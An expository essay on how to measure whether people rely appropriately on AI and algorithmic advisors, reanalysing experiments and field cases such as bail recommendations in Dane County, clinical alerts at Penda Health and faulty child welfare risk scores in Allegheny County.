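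The formulas give no finite value when either rate is 0 or 1, which often happens with few cases. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction that adds half a case to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and one case to each total. With this correction, the physician who always follows the advice has a d′ of about 0.15, close to the true value of zero. So a blind follower correctly scores near zero on d′, but gets a perfect score on discrimination loss.

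In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, including diagnoses of skin cancer and attempts to spot fake videos. When the AI system was right and the person's first judgment was wrong, people switched 34% of the time. When the system was wrong and the person's first judgment was right, people kept their answer 80% of the time. These averages correspond to a d′ (discrimination) of about 0.43 and a c (bias) of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and strongly favoured their own answers.

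The same averages allow a rough estimate of how much each weakness reduced accuracy. The system was right in about 62% of disagreements, so always following it would have made people right equally often. Participants were actually right about 52% of the time. With the same d′ but the best possible c, they would have been right about 63% of the time. Their weak discrimination could therefore add only about one percentage point to the accuracy of always following the advice.

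Berger and colleagues propose that when a person and the AI system disagree, a second person should judge the case without seeing the advice. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 points overall. They attribute the advantage both to people's difficulty telling right advice from wrong and to their reluctance to accept advice. But the second person sided with the system 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.48, which is hardly better than the 0.43 for people who saw the advice. On these averages, the advantage seems to come mostly from siding with the system more often.

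The averages hide differences between tasks, however. Berger and colleagues found that accepting more advice would have been enough to close the gap when people were spotting fake hotel reviews, a task where the system was much more accurate than they were. When judging whether book reviews were positive, where both were accurate, people would have needed to be much better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

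### What reanalysis found in earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three earlier experiments, and in each case it changed how the results should be interpreted. In the first, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with different kinds of AI help. The AI was so much better at this than people that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Even an ideal receiver would have gained little from using their own judgment as well, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

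People who were told the system's accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap of the words that influenced it. Both groups had similar reliance losses, but the group told the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. That smaller loss is puzzling, because the accuracy figure is the same for every review. It could help people decide in which cases to rely on the system only if they compared it with something that varied, such as their own confidence.

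Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on law-school admission test questions, using an AI system about as accurate as the participants. They suspected that the explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the advice more often than the ideal receiver would have, but found that almost all of their loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions rather than from this excess. Lowering people's general trust in the system would therefore have achieved little, so Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that help people recognise where the system is likely to fail.

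This diagnosis differs from the one Berger and colleagues' averages suggest, probably in large part because of the advisor's accuracy relative to the person's. When the two are about equally accurate, following more or less advice at random barely changes accuracy, so nearly all of the possible gain comes from choosing the right cases in which to follow the advice. But if the advisor is much more accurate, rejecting its advice at random lowers accuracy considerably.

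Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, use a related method to measure how much useful information people's decisions retain. They treat a decision as information and value it by how much seeing it would raise an ideal decision-maker's expected score. If an ideal decision-maker could predict the truth well from a person's answers alone, those answers must contain much of the relevant information.

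They applied this to an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes (fake footage made with AI). The available information consisted of people's own judgments, an AI system's predictions and seven features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The AI predictions held about 65% of the total value of this information, and unaided human judgments about 15%. After people had seen the AI predictions, their decisions held only about 30%.

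The advice therefore doubled the information in people's decisions, but people still failed to use more than half of the information in the predictions. Poorly chosen confidence levels do not explain this loss, because the ideal decision-maker would correct for consistent overconfidence or excessive caution. People must have ignored many useful predictions or responded to them in ways that had little to do with the truth.

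Always copying the AI system would have matched its 65% accuracy but left out what people knew. People and the system evidently used somewhat different information. For instance, knowing whether a face flickered would have improved human judgments more than the AI predictions, while knowing whether someone in the video had dark skin would have improved the AI predictions more.

### Does asking for a first judgment change the result?

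The third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed bears on whether the judge-advisor design affects the behaviour it is meant to measure. In it, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI system's prediction with the question, while others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups.

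Guo and colleagues found that people who gave a first judgment had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw the advice immediately. Asking for a first judgment seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely on the advice. This evidence is weak because the people who saw the advice immediately gave no first judgment, so any estimate of their reliance has to use a substitute.

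The effect may be larger in some settings, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it, and the screen can add to this reluctance. In the experiment on silent advisors by Wolczynski and colleagues, the final screen already had the person's first choice filled in, so keeping it took less effort than changing it. A preselected answer can cause spurious acceptance, but here it favoured the person's own judgment. Both groups saw the same screen, so the preselection cannot explain the difference between them, but it may have lowered acceptance in both.

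Forming an opinion first may also make people think harder about the case. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they can accept advice, among the methods that have improved reliance. An experiment that requires a first judgment does something similar, so its results may overstate how well people would rely on a product that shows its recommendation immediately.

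A first judgment may also differ from what the person would have thought without the advisor. Someone who expects help may put little effort into it, and past advice can influence it, as when Noti and Chen's participants almost stopped predicting zero risk. One precaution is to collect all the first judgments before showing anyone advice. In a house-price experiment, Guo and colleagues had people value 12 houses alone and then revise the same 12 estimates with AI help. This prevents the system from influencing the first judgments, but people must give twice as many answers, which would be hard to justify in a busy clinic.

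The design also requires a single recommendation to accept or reject. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a conversation with a chatbot, a person may find an argument convincing but reject its conclusion, or the system may argue for two options without choosing either. Earlier replies may also shape how the person understands the question before they decide. A first judgment recorded before the conversation would show that their answer had changed, but not which part of the conversation changed it.

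## What does an acceptance rate prove when the first judgment is missing?

Most advisory systems in everyday use never record the user's first judgment. Asking for one takes time, and a product that shows its suggestion immediately leaves no opportunity to ask. The log usually contains only the recommendation and the final action, so an acceptance rate calculated from it shows how often the two agree, but not whether the recommendation influenced the user. One exception is the system studied in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026). Health workers in two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan before seeing a language model's feedback, so the record contains both the unaided plan and the revised one.

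*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a tool that suggests replies to customer-support agents during live chats. Average adherence was 38%, according to *First study whether generative AI makes human workers more efficient*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Agents counted as adhering if they copied the suggested text or typed something very similar. But this includes agents who would have typed much the same reply anyway, which is probably common among the best agents because the tool learned from how they write.

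### Two groups with identical logs

Suppose two groups of physicians each match an advisor's recommendations in 80 of every 100 cases. Group A would have chosen the same actions in those 80 cases without any advice. Group B would have matched the advice in 50 cases without it, and copies it in 30 (60%) of the other 50. The two logs are identical, so no analysis of them can tell the groups apart.

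Now suppose the system still computes a recommendation for every case but hides it in some cases chosen at random. Group A matches the hidden recommendations 80% of the time, and group B 50%.

This is enough to estimate the reliance level, r, which is the share of would-be disagreements in which the physician takes the advice. Let m₁ be the match rate when the advice is shown and m₀ the match rate when it is hidden. If the advice never drives anyone away from the recommended action, the matches with advice are those that would have happened anyway plus a share r of the rest:

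m₁ = m₀ + r · (1 − m₀), so r = (m₁ − m₀) / (1 − m₀).

| | Match when shown | Match when hidden | Estimated reliance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 80% | 0 / 0.2 = 0 |
| Group B | 80% | 50% | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 |

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) calls this quantity the persuasion rate. Economists have used similar measures to study how news channels affect voting. The rate counts only cases where users would have disagreed with the recommendation if it had been hidden. A third group that matched 90% of hidden recommendations and 96% of visible ones would therefore also have a reliance level of 0.6, although the advice raised agreement by only 6 percentage points.

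The reliance estimate is less precise for people who usually agree with the advisor. With 100 hidden recommendations, chance could easily move the measured match rate by 8 points in group A and 10 points in group B. A match rate of 72% instead of 80% would put group A's reliance level at 0.29 instead of 0. In group B, an error of 10 points either way would put it at 0.5 or 0.67. A designer therefore needs to hide more recommendations from group A to get an equally precise estimate.

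### What the estimate assumes

The main assumption is that nobody rejects an option because the advisor recommended it. A physician who distrusts the advisor might abandon a treatment for that reason. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, derive bounds from the match rates for this case. The lower bound is the formula's result, or zero if that is negative, and the upper bound is the smaller of m₁ / (1 − m₀) and 1.

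For group B, the reliance level would be between 0.6 and 1. For group A, it could be anything from 0 to 1, because the advice might have persuaded physicians in all 20 cases where they would have disagreed with it and led them to reject it in 20 of the 80 cases where they would have agreed. The match rate would still be 80%. So an estimate of zero shows that the advice had no influence only if we can rule out that it led physicians to reject answers they would otherwise have given.

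The formula also assumes that people see the advice when the system shows it. Suppose group B's physicians open only half of the recommendations, regardless of what they would have chosen alone. Their match rate would be 65%, and the formula would give 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3, which is the effect of making advice available. If the log records which recommendations they opened, an analyst can restrict the denominator to would-be disagreements in which they opened the advice. That gives 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6, as before.

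Finally, hiding some advice must not change how people respond to the rest. But when Noti and Chen's participants saw less advice, they accepted a larger share of it. It is therefore safer to hide a tenth of the recommendations than to hide most of them.

### A judge in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or to require cash bail. An algorithm uses the person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and a set formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff computed the recommendation for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even.

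Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report how often the recommendations and decisions coincided in 1,891 cases. Their counts give the following figures:

| Recommendation | Judge matched it when hidden | Judge matched it when shown | Estimated reliance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% | 0.23 |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% | 0.15 |
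| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% | 0.19 |

A log of ordinary use would have shown the judge agreeing with the algorithm three-quarters of the time. The advice added only 5.6 percentage points to that rate, and the rest of the agreement would have occurred without it. The standard error of that increase is 2.0 points, so the reliance level could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.3.

Imai and colleagues had concluded that showing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. That is consistent with the rise in agreement, because seeing the recommendation led the judge to require cash bail more often when the algorithm recommended it and less often when it did not. Overall, the judge required it in 25.2% of cases with the recommendation hidden and 25.6% with it shown, so comparing only these totals would have missed the influence.

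### Why agreement can be high without influence

People and advisors often agree because they have the same information. The Dane County judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the person's criminal history and ties to the community. Without seeing the algorithm's recommendation, the judge required cash bail in 43% of the cases where the algorithm recommended it and in 15% of the others. When the judge saw the recommendation, the figures were 52% and 11%. A gap of 28 points therefore existed without the algorithm's influence, but an analyst who had only the second pair of figures might attribute the whole gap of about 40 points to the algorithm. Adjusting for the facts in the log would prevent this error only if the log contained everything relevant that the judge knew.

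Agreement also depends on how hard the cases are. Suppose physicians who never look at the advice match it in 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones. If the share of easy cases rises from 50% to 80%, agreement rises from 75% to 87%, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the staff had come to trust the system. Hard cases can also lead people and advisors to the same mistake. This may be why the second person in the comparisons by Berger and colleagues so often chose the AI system's wrong answer without having seen it.

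When people choose when to ask for advice, comparing cases with and without it can also be misleading. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. In its first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in about 60% of visits. Suppose a clinician asks only when unsure, and in those visits matches the advice 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they hadn't seen it. In the other visits, the clinician is confident and would match the advice 90% of the time without seeing it. Agreement is then 10 points lower in the visits with advice, even though the reliance level in those visits is 0.6.

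The resulting errors can be large. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, a 2015 study of Amazon, used sudden jumps in traffic to particular products to estimate how many of the shoppers who clicked on a recommendation would have reached the recommended product another way. It concluded that the recommendations caused only about a quarter of the traffic that came through them.

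### Using a control group in place of first judgments

An analyst can also compare different people judging the same cases, some with advice and some without. Berger and colleagues did this for four of their ten datasets, in which the people who received advice had not given a first judgment. They applied the same formula to each case, dividing the actual change by the potential for change. The potential is the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI system, and the actual change is the difference in agreement between the two groups.

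Berger and colleagues set the result to zero whenever people with advice agreed with the system less than the control group did, so chance differences can look like influence. Suppose advice has no effect, but agreement happens to rise from 40% to 60% in one case and fall from 60% to 40% in another. Pooling the two cases gives a reliance level of 0, but calculating them separately gives 0.33 and 0, an average of 0.17. Chance differences of this size would be common in one dataset, where only five people judged each case without advice. Berger and colleagues also assigned zero to cases where the whole control group agreed with the system, which lowers the average. Their finding that people accepted correct advice 34% of the time when it contradicted them therefore rests partly on rough estimates.

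The measured advantage of calling in a second person does not depend on these estimates, because it comes from comparing the accuracy of final decisions. It ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points across the datasets, and the method needed the second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases.

### Hiding advice from some people instead of some cases

A clinic may not want to hide a safety warning on randomly chosen visits. People also learn from the advice they see, so their choices when it is hidden may not show what they would have done if they had never had an advisor. One alternative is to give the tool to some people and not others.

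Penda Health did this with a later version of AI Consult, which runs in the background and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians in each clinic to receive the tool. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", logging the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, across 39,849 visits.

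At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts made almost no difference. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached its clinicians and gave them feedback on their use of it. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not. If we count a visit that ends without a red alert as a match, the formula gives (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

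Some of this effect came from clinicians learning to avoid problems before the tool flagged them. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. If Penda had instead hidden alerts in randomly chosen visits, clinicians would have carried these habits into the visits without alerts, and the comparison would have understated the tool's effect.

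### Staggered rollouts and score thresholds

Companies often introduce a tool to one team at a time, so an analyst can use the teams still waiting as a comparison. Suppose a team's match rate rises from 50% to 80% after it gets an advisor, while the rate in the waiting teams, where the advisor runs but its advice is hidden, rises from 50% to 55%. If the first team would otherwise have improved by the same 5 points, its reliance level is (0.80 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.56. Comparing only before and after would have given 0.6. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) develops this method, and notes that the result is again only a lower bound if the advice leads some people to reject an option they would otherwise have chosen.

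The customer-support tool was introduced to agents in stages. In the 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that access to it raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average among 5,172 agents. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. These results show that the tool affected agents' work, but not how often its suggestions changed what they wrote. A tool that only saved typing could also raise productivity, even if every agent would have sent the same reply without it. To measure its influence on the replies, researchers would need suggestions that were generated but not shown to each agent before they got access.

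Other systems show a warning only when a score passes a threshold. Cases just below and just above it should be nearly alike, so the cases just below indicate what people would do just above it without the warning. If staff contact 40% of students just below the threshold and 58% just above it, the reliance level near the threshold is 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.3. The level may be quite different for students at much higher risk. Staff may also take the lack of a warning as a sign that a student is fine, in which case the comparison is between two kinds of advice.

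*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Perdomo and colleagues that used this method on an early-warning system in Wisconsin's public schools. The study found that the risk scores had small effects on students' success. But the researchers lacked data on what schools did after receiving the scores, so they could not tell whether staff had ignored the warnings or acted on them to little effect.

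### Influence without good reasons

A suitable comparison can therefore measure influence without a record of anyone's first judgment. But group B's reliance level of 0.6 does not show why its physicians followed the advice. They may have checked it and found it sound, approved it without reading it, or clicked a preselected button. In all three cases, hiding the advice would lower their match rate to 50%.

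Advice can also influence decisions without improving them. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the recommendations did not change the judge's rate of wrong decisions. At Penda, managers told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues', which gave them a reason to clear alerts whether or not they found the advice convincing. Clinicians also had good medical reasons to respond, since independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the diagnosis check ended in red, compared with 21% where it ended in green. The fall in unresolved alerts could reflect either motive.

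*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a review of 1,000 red alerts from a later trial of the same tool. Experts rated about 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of all the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, but the experts considered their decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. So in at least 48% of cases, clinicians followed the advice at least partly and the experts judged the decision unjustified, perhaps because the clinicians had left out something important. To learn whether people follow advice for good reasons, researchers also need to know how people respond when the quality of the advice changes.

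## Can recorded choices and outcomes show that people had good reasons?

Organisations that use AI advisors often learn later how their decisions turned out, and sometimes learn that the advice was faulty. Researchers can combine this information with a record of what people chose in three ways to test whether people had good reasons for their choices. The table lists the tests from weakest to strongest.

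| Test | What the analyst needs | Blind follower of a good advisor | Person with good judgment who ignores the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would another action have done better on average? | Choices, outcomes and payoffs | Passes | Passes |
| Do choices predict outcomes beyond what the algorithm saw? | Choices, outcomes and all the algorithm's inputs | Fails | Passes if they know something extra |
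| Do people follow the advice less when it is faulty? | Choices, the advice shown and the corrected advice | Fails | Passes |

None of the three tests rules out coincidental agreement, because a person with good judgment can pass them all without reading the advice. To measure the advice's influence, an analyst still has to hide it at random in some cases or find an equivalent comparison.

### Would another action have done better?

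The first test comes from *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2015). An analyst collects all the cases in which a person chose a particular action and works out how each alternative would have scored in the same cases. If any alternative would have scored higher on average, the person fails the test. Economists call the condition for passing "no improving action switches".

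Suppose physicians accepted an advisor's recommendation to treat 100 patients, and the treatment helped 40 of them. If each right choice earns one point and each wrong choice earns none, the physicians scored 40 but would have scored 60 by refusing every time, so they fail the test.

In general, a person passes if, for every action a that they chose and every alternative b,

Σ P(a, θ) · [u(a, θ) − u(b, θ)] ≥ 0,

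where P(a, θ) is the share of recorded cases in which the state was θ and the person chose a. This is the obedience constraint, with the frequency of the person's choices in place of the frequency of the advisor's recommendations.

Whether the physicians pass depends on the assumed payoffs. If failing to treat someone who would benefit is twice as bad as treating someone needlessly, treating the 100 patients scores 80 and refusing to treat them scores 60. The same physicians then pass, as they do whenever failing to treat is at least 1.5 times as bad as treating needlessly. A failure may therefore mean only that the analyst assumed the wrong payoffs.

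Someone who blindly follows a good advisor passes the test because their record matches the advisor's. If 90% of the advice is right, refusing it would have been right only 10% of the time. Caplin and Martin give a similar example in the 2011 version of their paper, in which a student scores 100% on a multiple-choice exam without reading the questions because the first answer is always correct.

The test is better at detecting when people refuse advice without good reason. Suppose an advisor is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a physician accepts or refuses its advice by tossing a coin. The physician fails the test because 80% of the advice they refused was right.

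It is also a lenient test. When there are only two actions, a person passes if they do at least as well as they would by always taking the same action, whichever one it is. In Caplin and Martin's own experiment, participants made many mistakes but always passed. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) adds a stricter requirement, that people could not have done better by moving their attention between types of decision. A physician who reads more carefully when less is at stake could fail this version.

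Some logs don't record outcomes. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) shows what an analyst can still test using only how often a person takes each action. In the earlier example where 30% of patients would benefit, no information could justify treating more than 60% of all patients, so a physician who treats 70% fails the test even if no outcomes are checked. A physician who treats 50% passes it, even if they pick the patients by lottery.

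### Selective labels and prediction mistakes

In the treatment example, the analyst knew how each patient would have done under either choice. Real logs usually have selective labels, meaning that they record only the outcome of the action taken. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. An analyst can therefore calculate how many released defendants came back, but can't tell whether the judge was right to jail the others.

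*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) adapts the test to this problem. The analyst doesn't know the judge's payoffs either, or what the judge noticed in the courtroom. Rambachan proves that a judge's choices are always defensible if the payoffs may depend on every recorded characteristic of the defendant, or if the missing outcomes could take any value. The test therefore assumes that some characteristics, such as a record of missed hearings, affect the defendant's risk but not how bad the judge considers each kind of error. It also assumes some limit on what the missing outcomes could have been.

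New York City provides such a limit because its courts assign judges to defendants more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge sees 100 defendants with clean records and releases 60, of whom 3 miss their hearing. A lenient judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 95, of whom 6 miss theirs. If the other 5 would also have missed theirs, the total would be 11, so at most about 11 of the strict judge's 100 defendants would miss a hearing if all were released. Since 3 of those are among the 60 released, at most 8 of the 40 people the strict judge jailed, or 20%, would have missed a hearing.

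Now suppose that, among defendants with long records, 35% of those the strict judge released missed their hearings. Releasing this group implies that the judge's limit on acceptable risk is at least 35%, but jailing the first group implies that it is at most 20%. No single limit fits both decisions, whatever else the judge knew. Rambachan calls this a systematic prediction mistake.

By this test, at least 20% of the city's judges made such mistakes. In the 2022 draft, which covers 2008 to 2013, Rambachan found that these judges' beliefs varied too little between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases at these extremes never made the estimated results worse and improved them by up to 20%. Letting it decide every case could make them up to 25% worse, depending on how one weighs missed hearings against time in jail.

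The 20% is a minimum, since judges who pass the test may also make mistakes, but it depends on the assumption about payoffs. A judge who minds a missed hearing less when the defendant has a long record could fail the test without making a mistake. Many workplaces also don't assign cases at random. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that workers at a child maltreatment hotline take the calls that come in during their shifts, and that the kinds of calls vary with the time. A lenient night worker's record would then be a poor guide to the cases that a strict day worker turned away.

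### Do people know something the algorithm did not?

A person can pass the first test using only the advisor's knowledge. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tests whether people add knowledge of their own. If they don't, their decisions should be unrelated to the outcomes among cases where the algorithm has the same inputs.

Alur and colleagues pair cases that have the same or nearly the same inputs. They then create 1,000 altered versions of the record by swapping the two human decisions in each pair with a probability of one half. If the real decisions contain fewer mistakes than almost all the altered versions, the people who made them probably used information that was not among the inputs.

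They applied this audit to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient, and hospitals commonly base this decision on a risk score with nine inputs, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The physicians admitted 86% of patients, but only about 42% turned out to need admission, so 55% of the physicians' decisions were right. Admitting only the patients who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of those who needed admission, compared with the physicians' 99%.

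Yet the physicians had useful knowledge that the score left out. Alur and colleagues examined 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. Swapping the two decisions in a pair changes the number of mistakes only if both the decisions and the outcomes differ, which happened in 44 pairs. In 42 of these, swapping would have added mistakes. Without extra knowledge, this would be as unlikely as getting 42 heads in 44 tosses of a coin. For example, the physicians may have learned from patients whether they were taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not included in the score.

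Selective labels are less of a problem here than in bail decisions. The hospitals recorded whether discharged patients returned within 30 days, and a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. But the audit assumes that a decision does not affect the outcome. An admitted patient might receive an urgent procedure and so be counted as having needed admission, while a similar patient sent home might recover without one. This could explain some of the 42 pairs.

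A physician who always followed the score would fail the audit, even if the score were very accurate and they had good reason to defer to it, because the inputs would completely determine their decisions. Passing doesn't show that physicians usually think about the advice. The evidence of expertise came from 44 pairs in 1,000, so a group of physicians could pass by using their own knowledge occasionally and following the score blindly the rest of the time.

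### Student advising at Georgia State University

The original audit does not allow for people acting to change the outcome, as they do in many jobs. Schechtman and colleagues adapted it to a programme at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk and academic counsellors decided how to help. In a randomised trial, students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher after four years than those who received ordinary counselling. This shows that the programme as a whole helped, but not whether the counsellors chose the right help for each student.

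Five counsellors held 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 interventions they used in each. After removing students with incomplete data, the researchers analysed 3,507 meetings with 424 students. They paired students who were similar when they enrolled, then tested whether each intervention was related to the students' later results.

Five interventions passed, and together they made up 67% of those the counsellors recorded. Helping a student develop a degree plan was associated with a higher chance of good grades that term, and recommending a schedule was associated with staying enrolled. Asking a student to make an appointment, correcting their schedule and discussing problems with their progress were each associated with a lower chance of good grades.

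Schechtman and colleagues call a counsellor's action expertly targeted if it improves the student's outcome, the counsellor chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, and it works better because of the circumstances that this information revealed. In one case, a student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk long distances, so a counsellor found courses in nearby classrooms. The student later got high grades.

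They also prove that nobody can establish expert targeting from a record of the algorithm's inputs, the actions and the outcomes alone. For example, suppose counsellors recommend a schedule to half of a group of similar students. Of these, 80% enrol again, compared with 60% of the others, for whom a schedule would make no difference. There are at least two possible explanations:

- The first half had problems that a good schedule could solve. Only 40% of them would have enrolled again without one, and the counsellors recognised who they were.
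- The first half had mostly decided to stay already and asked for a schedule for that reason. The schedule had no effect, and 80% would have enrolled again anyway.

The counsellors targeted their help expertly in the first case but not in the second. The records are identical, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases. Counsellors who target their help expertly will pass the adapted audit unless two effects cancel exactly, but passing does not prove expert targeting. It shows only that the intervention changed the outcome for some students, that the counsellors used information the algorithm lacked, or both.

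The three interventions that went with lower grades may have done harm, or the counsellors may have been good at spotting students in trouble. Schechtman and colleagues read the counsellors' notes, which often mentioned money problems, career plans or personal circumstances. The notes are evidence that the counsellors used information the software did not have, but weaker evidence that their actions worked.

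The 67% may also overstate how much the counsellors knew that the software did not. The researchers had no access to the original risk predictions or details of the model, so they matched students only on what the university knew at enrolment. A counsellor who reacted only to last term's grades could pass, although the software may well have used those grades too.

### Knowledge that would not change the decision

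Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that even real extra knowledge can be useless for a decision. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of disease at 10%, and treatment is worthwhile above 25%. A radiologist's opinion might raise the estimate to 20% or lower it to 3%. Either way the prediction improves, but the right choice is still not to treat.

Shah and colleagues measure the value of a person's knowledge by "boundary regret", the loss a decision-maker suffers if they learn what the person thinks but still choose the action that looked best on the model's estimate alone. They prove that the value of consulting someone equals the average of this loss, so consulting them has no value if nothing they might say would change the best action.

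They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, with five radiologists each looking for five conditions, which gives 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. The radiologists' opinions and the model's estimates stayed the same, and only the weights given to false alarms and missed cases changed. When the two errors counted equally, the radiologists' opinions had some value in all 25 combinations. When a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a missed case, they had value in only seven. Even in the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion left the best action unchanged 97% of the time.

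This matters when reviewers have limited time. With equal costs and enough time to review 20% of the X-rays, choosing the cases with the highest expected boundary regret raised the average score by 0.164. Choosing the cases where the radiologist's opinion would most improve the prediction raised it by 0.092.

The objection seems less serious for the emergency physicians, whose extra knowledge visibly affected whom they admitted. The objection also makes constant acceptance harder to interpret. A receiver might study every case, know things the advisor does not, and still accept every recommendation because nothing they learn would change the best choice. Their log would look the same as that of someone who approves everything without reading it, and both would fail the expertise audit.

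### Faulty scores on a child welfare hotline

An analyst can get stronger evidence that people have good reasons for following advice by looking at what they do when the advice gets worse. Deliberately giving wrong advice about children at risk would be unethical, but a software fault gave wrong advice to child welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how they responded.

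The workers decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. For some cases, the tool wrongly read items in the county's records as zero and so displayed the wrong score, though it was usually close to the correct one. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to the end of 2017.

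If the score for removal from home was 18 or more, the tool marked the case for "mandatory" investigation. Workers could still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases marked mandatory | 66% |
| Cases marked mandatory only because of an error | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

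The workers investigated cases with a displayed score of 11–15 about twice as often when the score was too low. If they had followed the scores blindly, they would have investigated cases with the same score equally often, whether or not it was correct. They were less consistent about scores that were too high, and seemed to discount them only at the top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a related study in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges there tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow recommendations that were too low.

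The hotline workers could notice errors because they heard the details of the call and could look up the family's correct records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so newer workers might do less well.

But workers who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern. They would have investigated cases that deserved a higher score more often anyway, because those cases would have sounded more serious on the phone. There is some evidence that the tool did influence decisions. The overall share of cases investigated stayed at about 45% after its introduction, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation.

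The study also found that, among the same high-risk cases, workers investigated about equally often whatever score the tool displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made so little difference, it is unclear how it caused the rise. The tool may have changed how workers approached cases in general. Or, since most errors were small, there may have been too few badly wrong scores to measure precisely how workers responded to them.

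The supervisor rule also makes the 57% figure harder to interpret. Some workers may have believed the score, while others may have doubted it but investigated to avoid asking for approval. In other cases, the supervisor may have noticed the error. The gap between 57% and 66% therefore does not measure how many errors the workers themselves caught.

Finally, the corrected score is what the model should have displayed, but the model could still be wrong about the child. The investigation results provide a partial check. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11–15, the county opened a child welfare case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. This suggests the workers were right to investigate the first group more often. But because of selective labels, nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases the workers turned away.

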